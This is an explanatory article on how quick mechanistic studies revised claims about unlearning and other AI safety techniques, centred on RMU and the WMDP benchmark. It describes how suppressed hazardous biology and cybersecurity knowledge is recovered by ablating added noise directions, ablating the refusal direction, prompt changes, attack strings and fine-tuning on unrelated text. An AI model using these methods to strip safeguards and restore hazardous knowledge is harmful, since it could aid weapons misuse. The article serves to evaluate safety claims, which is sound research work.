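# How quick mechanistic studies have revised claims about AI safety techniques

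## What it means to check how a safety technique works

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its developers first train it on a very large amount of text, which gives it many abilities they want and some they don't, such as answering questions about dangerous biology. They then apply safety techniques, which are training methods or tools meant to make the model less dangerous. Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. Unlearning is meant to remove specified knowledge while keeping the rest. Other techniques target backdoors, which are behaviours that somebody has trained into a model and that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

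Developers usually judge a safety technique with a benchmark, a fixed set of scored questions or requests. If the score on hazardous questions drops to the level of guessing while scores on ordinary questions hold up, the technique seems to have worked, but the scores don't show why. Two models can produce identical answers by quite different computations, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks and how it produces their behaviour). A model that scores no better than guessing may have lost the dangerous knowledge, or it may still have all of it and produce gibberish whenever the subject comes up.

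Prompts alone often can't tell these two apart. A prompt that draws out a dangerous answer proves that the model has the capability, but failed prompts can't prove that it doesn't, because testers can't try every prompt. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) notes that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour that testers find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible. A mechanism check instead tests what the technique changed inside the model.

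### Suppression and removal

Suppression leaves a capability or behaviour in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and stops it from showing. Removal takes it out.

Most safety techniques work by fine-tuning, which gives some reason to expect that they suppress capabilities rather than remove them. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) describe fine-tuning as further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset, with a learning rate (roughly, the size of each adjustment to the weights) often ten to a thousand times lower than before. They fine-tuned small models that they had built or trained to have precisely known abilities. In one test they wrote a program for counting one letter directly into a model's weights, then fine-tuned the model to count a different letter. The two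 counts always differed by the same amount in the fine-tuning data, so the model could get the right answer by adding a constant to the old count. Across their experiments, fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying capability. It typically added a thin "wrapper" on top, and the model used the old capability again after they pruned a few weights or neurons. These were toy models, though a language model trained on simple children's stories behaved similarly.

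*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) examines an even simpler case, in which a network outputs which features its input contains and training lowers one of those outputs. If training can change only the output stage, the internal representation of that feature necessarily stays intact. If the earlier parts can change too, training on the other outputs can weaken the representation, so there are degrees between hiding a feature and deleting it.

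Researchers have proposed strict standards for when a model counts as having forgotten something. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, require "true forgetting", meaning that the model's outputs and internal workings are like those of a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data. None of the methods they reviewed met this standard. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, require that no layer of the network still represent the forgotten content, and they built a test for this on image classifiers rather than language models. They used each of 12 methods to make a classifier forget one class of picture, such as birds. They then copied the original classifier's internal features for birds into the treated one to see if it would recognise birds again. With most of the methods, it did. One method had cut accuracy on birds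 to 6%, and copying in the features restored it to 100%.

But the same happened with a classifier that Jang and colleagues had retrained without any birds, which went from 0% to more than 95%. They attribute this to starting the retraining from a network already trained on a larger collection of images. They may well be right, but the test also supplies the missing features from outside, at ten times the measured difference, so strictly speaking it measures whether the later layers can still use those features. A method that resets whole layers stayed at 0%.

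Whether the difference between suppression and true forgetting matters depends on the threat model, which describes what an attacker can know and do. Shankar and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers, who can only send prompts and read answers, from gray-box attackers, who also know something about the model or the technique, and white-box attackers, who have the weights. Suppression is good enough for a publisher worried that a chatbot will reproduce a novel word for word, because the attackers in that case are people typing prompts. For hazardous knowledge, which a determined attacker with access to the weights may try to recover, Shankar and colleagues regard only true forgetting as a meaningful defence.

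Results from Che and colleagues show the size of the gap. They treated Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with eight unlearning methods and then attacked the results. Before treatment, the model correctly answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions on dual-use biology. After a method called Erasure of Language Memory, it scored 24%, about what guessing would give. The best of five prompt-based attacks raised the score to 38%, and the best attack that altered activations or weights raised it to 71%. The method therefore gave a fair amount of protection against attackers who could only write prompts, but none against attackers who had the weights.

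Developers of closed models need to care too. Weights can leak, and some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an online interface. Che and colleagues also found that models that gave way to tampering tended to give way to prompt attacks, including kinds that the defences had not trained against. Suppression can fail even without an attacker. Jain and colleagues raise the risk that, if safety training is a thin wrapper, a customer who fine-tunes the model for an unrelated job may remove it by accident.

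### The residual stream and its directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the text into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a second part (the MLP) that works on each token separately. Both parts read the token's vector, compute something from it and add the result back in:

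new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. This running vector is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and is, at any point, the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. It has 768 numbers per token in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, according to *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026). In large models it can have tens of thousands.

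A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text. Unlike its weights, they change from one text to the next, so researchers examine them to see what the model is doing with a particular request.

There is no reason to expect any one of the 768 numbers to mean something. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are vectors in activation space along which some property varies, such as whether a request is harmful. The method that takes the least compute is the difference in means. This means running the model on two contrasting sets of texts, averaging the activations at some layer for each set, and subtracting one average from the other. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues used this method in *Refusal in Language Models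 Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) to find a direction that controls refusal. They computed a candidate for every layer and several token positions from only 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and kept the one that worked best on a further 32 requests of each kind.

With a direction in hand, a researcher can take it away. Directional ablation subtracts from an activation x its component along a direction r, where r has length 1:

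x′ = x − (x·r)r

The term x·r is the dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. It measures how far x extends along r.

Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the average activation is (4, 5) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives r = (0.6, 0.8). A request with activation (5, 5) has a component along r of 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component along r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The subtraction removes only the part of the activation that lies in the "harmful" direction.

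Ablation also moves the two averages, which start with components of 6.4 and 1.4 along r, to the same point, (0.16, −0.12). Later layers can therefore no longer use the difference between them. But the harmless average has also lost its component of 1.4. Zero wasn't the normal value for either kind of request, and this is one way ablation can cause errors of its own.

In a real model, Arditi and colleagues apply the subtraction at every layer and every token, because a later layer could otherwise add the direction back to the residual stream.

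### What each kind of test can establish

A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to detect a property. It multiplies each number in the activation by a coefficient, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In the example above, the coefficients would be the entries of r and the threshold would be 3.9, halfway between the two averages. The request at (5, 5) scores 7, so the probe classifies it as harmful.

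A successful probe shows that the information is present, but even this conclusion needs a comparison. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks of a probe's accuracy, "Is that a high/low number?" *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, describes a control that gives each word a random label, so that a probe can succeed only by memorising. A flexible, non-linear probe reached 97.3% accuracy at naming parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels. Most of its accuracy on parts of speech could therefore have come from the probe's own capacity to learn, with little help from the model under study. Linear probes leave a wider gap between the real task and the control, which is a good argument for using them.

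A probe can also detect information in a model's activations that no later layer uses. For this reason, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, want researchers to use probes to generate hypotheses and to confirm those hypotheses by intervening. A failed probe proves even less. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls a negative result weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that a linear classifier could not find the property at the location probed.

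In an intervention, a researcher changes a model's activations and observes the effect on its output. If ablating a direction stops the model from refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, then refusal depends on that direction. This is much stronger evidence than a probe can give, but it also has limits. If an ablation changes nothing, the model may hold the same information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues warn. If the output does change, the intervention may have disturbed several features at once, so it establishes influence but not the whole mechanism.

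Retraining shows how easily a behaviour returns. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned their treated models on a little of the original training data, and the hidden capability revived after a few steps. Che and colleagues needed at most 16 steps of fine-tuning to undo leading unlearning methods in a full-sized language model. However, retraining may teach the capability afresh, particularly when the retraining text covers the forgotten subject. A fast return suggests that the capability was still there, ideally judged against a model that never had it and gets the same retraining. A return after training on unrelated text is stronger evidence, because that text is less likely to have taught the capability.

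All these tests are better at disproving removal than at proving it. Barez and colleagues list verifying that a capability is absent among the tasks that most need mechanistic analysis, and behavioural tests indeed can't verify this. But a failed probe, an ablation without effect and a slow relearning curve can each have causes other than removal, and combining them makes removal more plausible without settling the question. A single successful recovery is enough to show that the capability was still there, provided the test itself did not supply what came back.

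### Quick studies and their outcomes

That asymmetry helps to explain how small studies can overturn large claims. A quick study takes days to weeks, covers one model or a few, and often appears as an informal forum post before a paper, or instead of one. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a forum post from 2024, is an example. It took a few days and covered a single pair of models, an original and a version treated with RMU (an unlearning method that scrambles activations on hazardous text). The work would have taken much longer if the developers of RMU had not put their code and models online. A study of one pair doesn't show how the method behaves on other models, and forum posts aren't peer reviewed, but this one included code that readers could use to reproduce its main result.

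A mechanism check can refute, narrow or explain the original claim. It refutes the claim if its findings contradict the claim as stated. It narrows the claim if it shows that the claim holds for fewer attackers, models or measures than stated. It explains the claim if the claim is true and the check shows how the technique produces the result.

One experiment can lead to any of these verdicts, depending on what the developers claimed. For example, a study might find that subtracting one direction from an unlearned model's activations brings back the hazardous answers. If the developers claimed that their unlearning method removed the knowledge from the weights, the study refutes that claim. If they claimed that attackers could not get at the knowledge, the study narrows the claim to attackers who can't access the activations. If they reported only that the model scored near chance on a benchmark,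 they were right, and the study explains the score. Even in that case, anyone relying on the method has learned that a single subtraction undoes it.

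## Unlearning: the RMU method and the noise it adds

The example just given is close to what happened with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the method and the benchmark used to judge it. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions are a proxy because they cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, and the experts who wrote them removed any that might help an attacker directly. They kept 122 of the removed biology questions private. Zephyr-7B, an open model, scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the proxy seems reasonable at least for biology.

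Every WMDP question has four options, so guessing yields about 25%. The test compares the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next letter, and counts the most probable one as its answer. Refusing to answer therefore doesn't lower the score, because the test ignores whatever else the model would have written. Researchers still use WMDP this way. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* compared a new unlearning method with RMU by the accuracy of the resulting models on WMDP.

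### What Li and colleagues claimed

They applied RMU to three open models for biology and cybersecurity. They left out chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. The table gives the scores before and after RMU, in percent. MMLU is a test of general knowledge, also with four options per question.

| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
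| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Three earlier unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr. The most effective of them on biology still left the model scoring 43.8% on that subject, and it lowered the model's MMLU score by about seven points. But RMU also removed some harmless knowledge. Zephyr's score on the virology questions in MMLU fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give, and its score on computer security fell from 65% to 45%.

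Li and colleagues also tested whether the knowledge was gone. They trained linear probes to pick out the right answer from the activations at each layer, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. From this they inferred that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially". They then ran GCG, an automated search for strings of text that make a model comply, on just one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt, in an experiment they call qualitative. Against the ordinary Yi-34B, the search succeeded in under 50 steps. The RMU version was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computing.

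The Center for AI Safety, which convened the consortium behind the benchmark, went further in its launch statement, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*. It wrote that existing safeguards teach a model to suppress hazardous knowledge, whereas unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether". The statement was about CUT, RMU's immediate predecessor, but it is the clearest version of what many readers took unlearning to mean.

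Li and colleagues are more careful in the current version of their paper, last revised in November 2026. They write that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers. In their threat model, the attacker uses a closed model through the API that a company offers to paying customers, and sees the output and its probabilities but not the activations. If the company lets customers fine-tune the model, it can apply RMU after the fine-tuning and before anyone uses the result, so the attacker never trains the unlearned model. The threat model excludes attackers who can download the weights, and Li and colleagues write that they could trivially restore the knowledge.

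They still recommend unlearning for open models too, to "expunge hazardous knowledge" before release and so prevent misuse of the model as released. This makes it important to know what an RMU model's weights still contain.

### The two losses

RMU is a kind of fine-tuning, so it works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the developers want. A language model's loss usually depends on the text it produces, but RMU's loss depends on the activations at one layer in the middle of the model.

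Write a for the original model's activation at that layer for some token, and a′ for the activation of the model in training. On hazardous text, RMU pushes a′ towards a fixed target:

forget loss = average over tokens of ‖a′ − c·u‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, also called its norm. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, which the developers draw once before training and then keep. The number c sets how far out the target lies. On other text, RMU holds a′ close to where it was:

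retain loss = average over tokens of ‖a′ − a‖²

Training then lowers the sum of the two, with a number α that sets how much the second counts:

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

In two dimensions again, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, the target is (6, 8). A token of hazardous text with activation (1, 2) is 5 away from the target in one dimension and 6 in the other, so it contributes 25 + 36 = 61 to the forget loss. If training moves the activation to (5, 7), the contribution falls to 1 + 1 = 2. An ordinary token whose activation drifts from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1) adds only 0.01 to the retain loss, but multiplying by α = 1,200, the value Li and colleagues used for Zephyr, raises this to 12. Training can thus move the activations of hazardous text a long way while barely changing the others.

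The hazardous biology text came from the scientific papers behind the WMDP questions, and the cybersecurity text came from documents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The ordinary text came from Wikipedia. In Zephyr, RMU computed the loss at layer 7 and changed only the MLPs of layers 5, 6 and 7.

Li and colleagues think RMU stops a model from answering because later layers have difficulty processing activations that are much longer than usual. They reached this explanation through CUT, a method meant to push activations toward a novice's understanding of the subject. Further tests showed that the direction made no difference and that the gain came from the greater length. RMU, which uses a random direction in place of the "novice" one, performed just as well.

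So the developers already knew that their method worked by disturbing activations. The losses alone don't determine what happens to the knowledge. If training brought the forget loss to zero, every token of every hazardous text would have the same vector after layer 7. Later layers receive only these vectors, so they couldn't distinguish one question from another, and subtracting a vector couldn't recover the lost information. But training might stop short of that and only add a large vector to the usual activation. In that case the original information would still be there, along with whatever ability the later layers have to use it.

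### A few days with one pair of models

On 23 July 2024, Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai published the forum post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, which they wrote during the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, a training programme for alignment researchers. They studied Zephyr-7B and the RMU version of it that Li and colleagues had released. Arditi was also the lead author of the study that found a single direction for refusal, and he used the same tools here.

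In the first test, both models received a few hazardous prompts. The original model answered in ordinary sentences, while the RMU model produced line breaks, stray words and the word "The" over and over.

Arditi and Chughtai next compared the two models' activations at the last token of each prompt. The vectors pointed in similar directions up to layer 8 and differed dramatically from there on. The norm of the RMU model's activations also jumped at layer 8. This jump was to be expected, because the loss applies to what Li and colleagues call the output of layer 7, which is the input to layer 8. But it suggested the simple hypothesis that the RMU model adds a large fixed vector, which they call "junk", to the residual stream in hazardous contexts and otherwise behaves like the original.

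If RMU works by adding a vector to the model's activations, removing that vector should restore the model's original behavior. To find the vector, the researchers took a difference in means between two models, rather than between two sets of prompts. They ran the same hazardous prompts through both models and subtracted the original model's average activation from the RMU model's. Because the prompts were the same for both models, their contribution cancelled out, leaving roughly the vector that RMU had added. They did this separately for biology and cybersecurity, because RMU had trained on each subject separately, and then ablated both directions from all of the RMU model's activations.

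After the ablation, the model answered hazardous prompts in coherent sentences again instead of gibberish, and its activations came much closer to the original model's in both direction and norm. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, because the ablation only subtracts and so can't teach a model anything about viruses.

However, coherent answers can still be wrong. On one biology question, the original model had named a specific fact, but the repaired model replied in fluent English that no such fact was known. To measure knowledge separately from fluency, Arditi and Chughtai used WMDP again.

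### How much came back

They measured recovery as the share of the lost score that the ablation restored:

recovery = (ablated − RMU) / (original − RMU)

For biology, Li and colleagues' scores are 63.7% for the original and 31.2% for the RMU model. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, give the score after Arditi and Chughtai's ablation as 54.2%. The calculation is

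(54.2 − 31.2) / (63.7 − 31.2) = 23.0 / 32.5 ≈ 0.71

or about 71%. For cybersecurity the recovery was about 45%. RMU had cost Zephyr 44.0 − 28.2 = 15.8 points there, so the ablation must have restored about 7 of them and brought the score to roughly 35%.

These percentages are easy to misread because of the 25% that a model gets for nothing. One might compare 54.2 with 63.7 directly and conclude that the ablated model has 85% of the original's knowledge, but 25 points of each score could come from guessing. Suppose that a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest. Its score is then k + (1 − k)/4, and solving for k gives

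k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

On this assumption, the original Zephyr could answer about 52% of the biology questions without guessing, the RMU model 8% and the ablated model 39%. These figures are rough, because real models can often rule out an option or two. Recovery is still 71%, because the correction shifts and scales all three scores in the same way and so cancels out of the ratio. This is a good reason to report recovery rather than a ratio of raw scores.

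The original Zephyr scored only 19 points above chance on the cybersecurity questions, so RMU had little to remove. A one-point change in score therefore shifts the recovery figure by about 6 percentage points, compared with 3 for biology, which makes the 45% recovery for cybersecurity less reliable than the biology figure. Łucki and colleagues found their own cybersecurity results more volatile for the same reason.

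The post doesn't include a control, such as ablating random directions, to rule out that any disturbance of the activations would have raised the score. A later forum post, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, does. In an RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ablating the difference between the two models recovered 57% of the lost biology score, while ablating random directions recovered nothing significant. But when the model wrote out its reasoning on a small sample of questions where the ablation had changed its answer, the reasoning supported the correct answer in only 40% of cases. For answers that had been correct all along, the figure was 63%, so part of the problem was in the RMU model itself. Still, a recovered score on a multiple-choice test probably overstates how much usable knowledge has come back.

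### What did not come back

After the ablation, 29% of the lost biology score and 55% of the lost cybersecurity score were still missing, so the "mostly" in the post's title fits biology but not cybersecurity. Arditi and Chughtai concluded that RMU works in two ways. The "shallow" one suppresses knowledge by adding noise, and the "deep" one leaves the model unable to access the knowledge even after the noise is removed.

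Arditi and Chughtai offered a hypothesis for the second in a footnote. Each neuron in an MLP has an input direction and an output direction. When the residual stream extends far along the input direction, the neuron becomes active and adds its output direction to the stream. RMU's code changes only the output directions. A neuron that used to respond to text about viruses, for example, will still respond to it, but now it writes noise instead of something useful for the answer. Subtracting the noise doesn't restore the neuron's earlier contribution, so that part of the knowledge would really be lost. They ran preliminary experiments to check this, but the results were inconclusive.

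Another possible explanation is that the ablation was too crude. It used one averaged direction per subject, measured at a single token position, for every layer of the model. It also removed whatever the original model had kept along those directions. Łucki and colleagues later used a separate direction for each layer and recovered nearly the whole score in both subjects. This counts against the hypothesis, because subtracting a direction can't restore what a repurposed neuron no longer writes. Such neurons may exist, but their old contributions evidently weren't necessary for Zephyr to do well on WMDP.

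Li and colleagues' linear probes failed despite this remaining knowledge because they were trained to find the correct answer in the activations, and a model has to work out the answer as it processes the question through its layers. In the untreated Zephyr, Łucki and colleagues could read correct answers from the activations at layer 19, long after the point where RMU adds its noise. In the RMU model, the layers that would normally produce the answer receive noise and never produce it, so a probe has nothing to find at any layer. The weights of those layers can still contain the knowledge needed to produce the answer. The probes showed that the RMU model wasn't working out the answers, and Li and colleagues took this as evidence that it no longer could.

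### The RMU team's replies

Members of the RMU team replied in the comments under Arditi and Chughtai's post. The first explained that the paper had mostly addressed attackers who fine-tune a model through an API, with the company applying unlearning afterwards. Probes and GCG had seemed enough for that case, but the commenter said tests against a broader set of attackers were useful. A later commenter pointed out that the paper had itself reported that RMU was vulnerable to attackers with the weights.

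In an appendix, Li and colleagues report a test in which they used the first version of their method to unlearn cybersecurity in Mistral-7B, the model Zephyr is derived from. They then fine-tuned the model on the same hazardous documents they had used for the unlearning. Its score on WMDP-Cyber recovered, and they concluded that the method "does not mitigate risks from open-source models".

The post nonetheless showed, as the appendix couldn't, that most of the biology knowledge had remained in the model. The appendix's fine-tuning on hazardous documents could have retaught that knowledge, but Arditi and Chughtai recovered most of the biology score without giving the model anything to learn from.

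The first commenter was also no longer sure whether to class RMU as unlearning or as a robust form of refusal, and thought "circuit breaking", the name of a later method built on similar ideas, might be a better description. One of the post's two authors replied that he thinks of refusal as a classifier in front of the model that flags harmful requests, so an attacker who fools it gets the model's full capability. He thinks unlearning should interfere with the capability itself.

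By that standard, RMU looks much like refusal. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) summarises the mechanism as detecting a harmful prompt and then adding a large vector that overwrites the residual stream. An RMU model must therefore still be able to recognise hazardous biology in order to add the noise at the right time. Unlike refusal, though, the noise disrupts all later processing, not just the choice of reply. This probably makes RMU harder to get around with prompts alone, although later tests found prompts that partly succeed.

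### Refuted, narrowed or explained

Li and colleagues' benchmark results were correct, and the post explains them. RMU brings WMDP scores close to chance with little loss of general knowledge, largely by adding noise in hazardous contexts.

This study also doesn't refute the claim that RMU protects against attackers who can only use an API, because they can't access the activations. This protection depends on the company applying RMU after every round of customer fine-tuning, as the threat model assumes.

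The evidence most undermines the claim that RMU removes information. For biology, the ablation refutes the statement that RMU does more than mask the information, at least for most of what the benchmark measures. The post's evidence was too weak to show the same for cybersecurity, but the finer ablation extended the result. The launch statement's "from the model altogether" is also wrong if CUT worked the same way as RMU, which Li and colleagues say it did.

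Releasing only the RMU version of Zephyr would do little to stop attackers. Arditi and Chughtai needed the original model to find the noise, but Łucki and colleagues later found directions using the unlearned model alone, and ablating them raised its biology score from about 30% to between 52% and 55%. An attacker can also make the change permanent by editing the weights, which has the same effect as ablating the activations. A developer who publishes an RMU model because it scores near chance on WMDP is therefore still publishing most of the hazardous biology knowledge.

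## Whether unlearning removes knowledge: later tests and the dispute over them

Unlike RMU, most unlearning methods train on the model's output. Gradient difference makes the text to be forgotten less probable and ordinary text more probable. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the text to be forgotten as an answer the model should avoid. Neither method adds noise on purpose, so either might remove knowledge even if RMU doesn't.

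Researchers have since tested more than a dozen unlearning methods, mostly by trying to recover the knowledge, and they have usually succeeded. They disagree about whether the recovered knowledge was in the model all along or came from the test.

### Changed prompts

The easiest test is to change the prompt. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) compares eight techniques on three families of models. RMU held up, as did TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. But after Erasure of Language Memory, one simple change to the prompt brought accuracy back to 57.3%. Che and colleagues' best prompt attack had reached only 38%, so the protection they measured depended partly on which prompts they tried. RMU resisted the prompt attacks even though the ablation in Zephyr had shown that it leaves most of the biology knowledge in the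 weights.

*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) reports that translating a question, rephrasing it or first showing the model five solved examples can raise accuracy more than tenfold. This figure needs some care because the model writes its answer and gets no credit if it doesn't answer, so one that mostly produces gibberish scores far below the 25% expected from guessing. Dividing the overall accuracy by the accuracy on answered questions gives the share of questions the model answered. The table shows two of the paper's models on WMDP-Bio, in percent, before and after the most effective prompt change. LLMU is an older method that makes the hazardous text less probable.

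| Model | Overall accuracy | Share answered | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LLMU | 3.0 → 37.4 | 5 → 77 | 59 → 49 |
| Zephyr-7B with RMU | 14.6 → 29.3 | 37 → 91 | 39 → 32 |

The LLMU model clearly retained a good deal of biology knowledge. The RMU model's score doubled mainly because it answered more often, and its answers were not much better than guesses. So despite its title, this study also found that RMU resists prompts fairly well.

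Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, suggest why prompts can recover forgotten answers. They measured how much each word of a question contributed to the answer and found that unlearned models often stopped relying on the words that had mattered before. Prompts that stressed those words recovered on average 51% of the forgotten answers about news articles and 31% of those about the Harry Potter books. Recovery was again lowest for RMU, at 10% and 14%. Zhang and colleagues used the original model to find the important words and tried several combinations per question, so the test favored the attacker.

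### Relearning from loosely related text

RMU is much less effective once an attacker can fine-tune the model. Łucki and colleagues trained an RMU version of Zephyr on five samples of text it was supposed to retain, and its biology score rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% for the original model.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did similar experiments in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* on three benchmarks. Fine-tuning on public medical articles led one unlearned model to output harmful knowledge about bioweapons, and fine-tuning on general encyclopaedia text about Harry Potter led another to recite passages from the novels word for word. The medical result is ambiguous, since the articles may have taught the model some of the relevant biology. The Harry Potter result is harder to explain that way, because a general description of the books doesn't contain their text, so the passages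 must already have been in the model's weights.

Retraining on text about other subjects can also restore unlearned knowledge. After Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr on general web text, the RMU version scored 65.7% on WMDP-Bio and the LLMU version 66.2%, compared with 66.3% for the original model. In most cases, 100 training steps were enough. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that shared topic plays only a limited role and that shared sentence structure matters more. Varying the repetitive sentence patterns in the text used for unlearning made the forgetting faster and harder to reverse.

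A 2026 forum study used training data further from biology, fine-tuning six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school-level mathematics problems. One of the six was the RMU version on which the study had repeated Arditi and Chughtai's ablation. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio. ILU-RMU and NPO-ILU are variants of RMU and NPO, and IDK-AP trains a model to reply that it doesn't know.

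| Method | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 → 69.5 | 62.5 → 59.2 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0 → 57.8 | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 → 49.3 | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 → 44.3 | 54.7 → 57.1 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 → 54.1 | 24.9 → 54.7 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 → 40.4 | 47.3 → 41.1 |

Fine-tuning restored 92% of the score lost to RMU but only 14% of the score lost to IDK-AP. RMU had resisted prompts best, yet it was the easiest to undo by fine-tuning. This makes sense if RMU mostly adds noise, because training only has to remove the noise.

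Some of the other rows are less informative than they seem. Gradient difference had reduced the model to guessing on general knowledge too, so the mathematics training probably repaired the whole model. The two NPO versions wrote incoherent text whatever the question, so their higher scores are weak evidence of recovered knowledge.

### Whether forgetting works through refusal

The same forum study tested whether these results arise because unlearned models retain the answers but refuse to give them. If so, ablating the direction that controls refusal should bring the answers back. The study could extract a clean refusal direction from only one of the six models, ILU-RMU, so the test was meaningful only for that model. Ablating the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%, but the WMDP-Bio score didn't recover, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4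 percentage points.

The other models could not be tested properly. In the RMU version, ablation reduced refusals only partly. The IDK-AP model complied with most harmful requests even before ablation, although the original model refused 98% of them, so this unlearning method had damaged another safeguard. The remaining three models produced text too broken to interpret.

Ablating the difference between the original and the unlearned model, as Arditi and Chughtai did, recovered 61% of ILU-RMU's lost score, so the knowledge was still there, but refusal did not hide it. Forgetting and refusal are therefore separate mechanisms in ILU-RMU, though one model is too few to conclude the same about unlearning in general.

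### The objection that tests supply the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, dispute the conclusion that most of these studies draw. The group, which includes researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the UK AI Security Institute, argues that many tests can't show whether an answer was still in the model or was supplied by the test. It doesn't argue that unlearning works.

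Their best evidence concerns TOFU, a widely used benchmark in which models learn and then forget facts about 200 fictional authors. The researchers fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model that Microsoft released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about these authors. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions improved significantly, although it had never seen the answers. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model pick the right option. A relearning test on TOFU would therefore show some apparent recovery even in a model that had forgotten everything.

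They make a similar argument about prompts. Łucki and colleagues had searched for a string of 100 tokens that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio to nearly 55%. Picking one of four options takes 2 bits, so the correct answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions amount to

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 15 bits, so a 100-token string can carry about 1,500 bits, enough to contain all those answers.

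But the string may not contain the answers, even though it has room for them. The search used fewer than ten questions, and it is hard to see how the string could have picked up the answers to a thousand others. Feng and colleagues try to show that this can happen. They trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, searched for a string using that model and seven questions, and gave the string to the original small model. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The experiment doesn't show whether the string carried answers over, as they believe, or helped the original model use what it already knew.

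Their point about answer formats is stronger. With the attack string, accuracy was 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but only 26.3% when they checked what the model wrote. Likewise, fine-tuning restored the scores of NPO models when Feng and colleagues compared the letters' probabilities, but not when they compared those of the answers' full text. A model that can choose the right letter but can't state the answer is of limited use to an attacker. The forum study's finding that written reasoning often failed to support a recovered answer is consistent with this.

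Mathematics problems are unlikely to contain information about virology, so the objection about added information is weak against that experiment, though the objection about formats still applies.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had already designed a test to avoid reteaching. They start from a strict definition. Suppose that the answer to a question could have been either 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer if nobody could tell from the resulting weights which of the two the original model had learned. In symbols, if Y is the answer, θ the original weights and U the unlearning method, then

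I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a real model, so they estimate it:

1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
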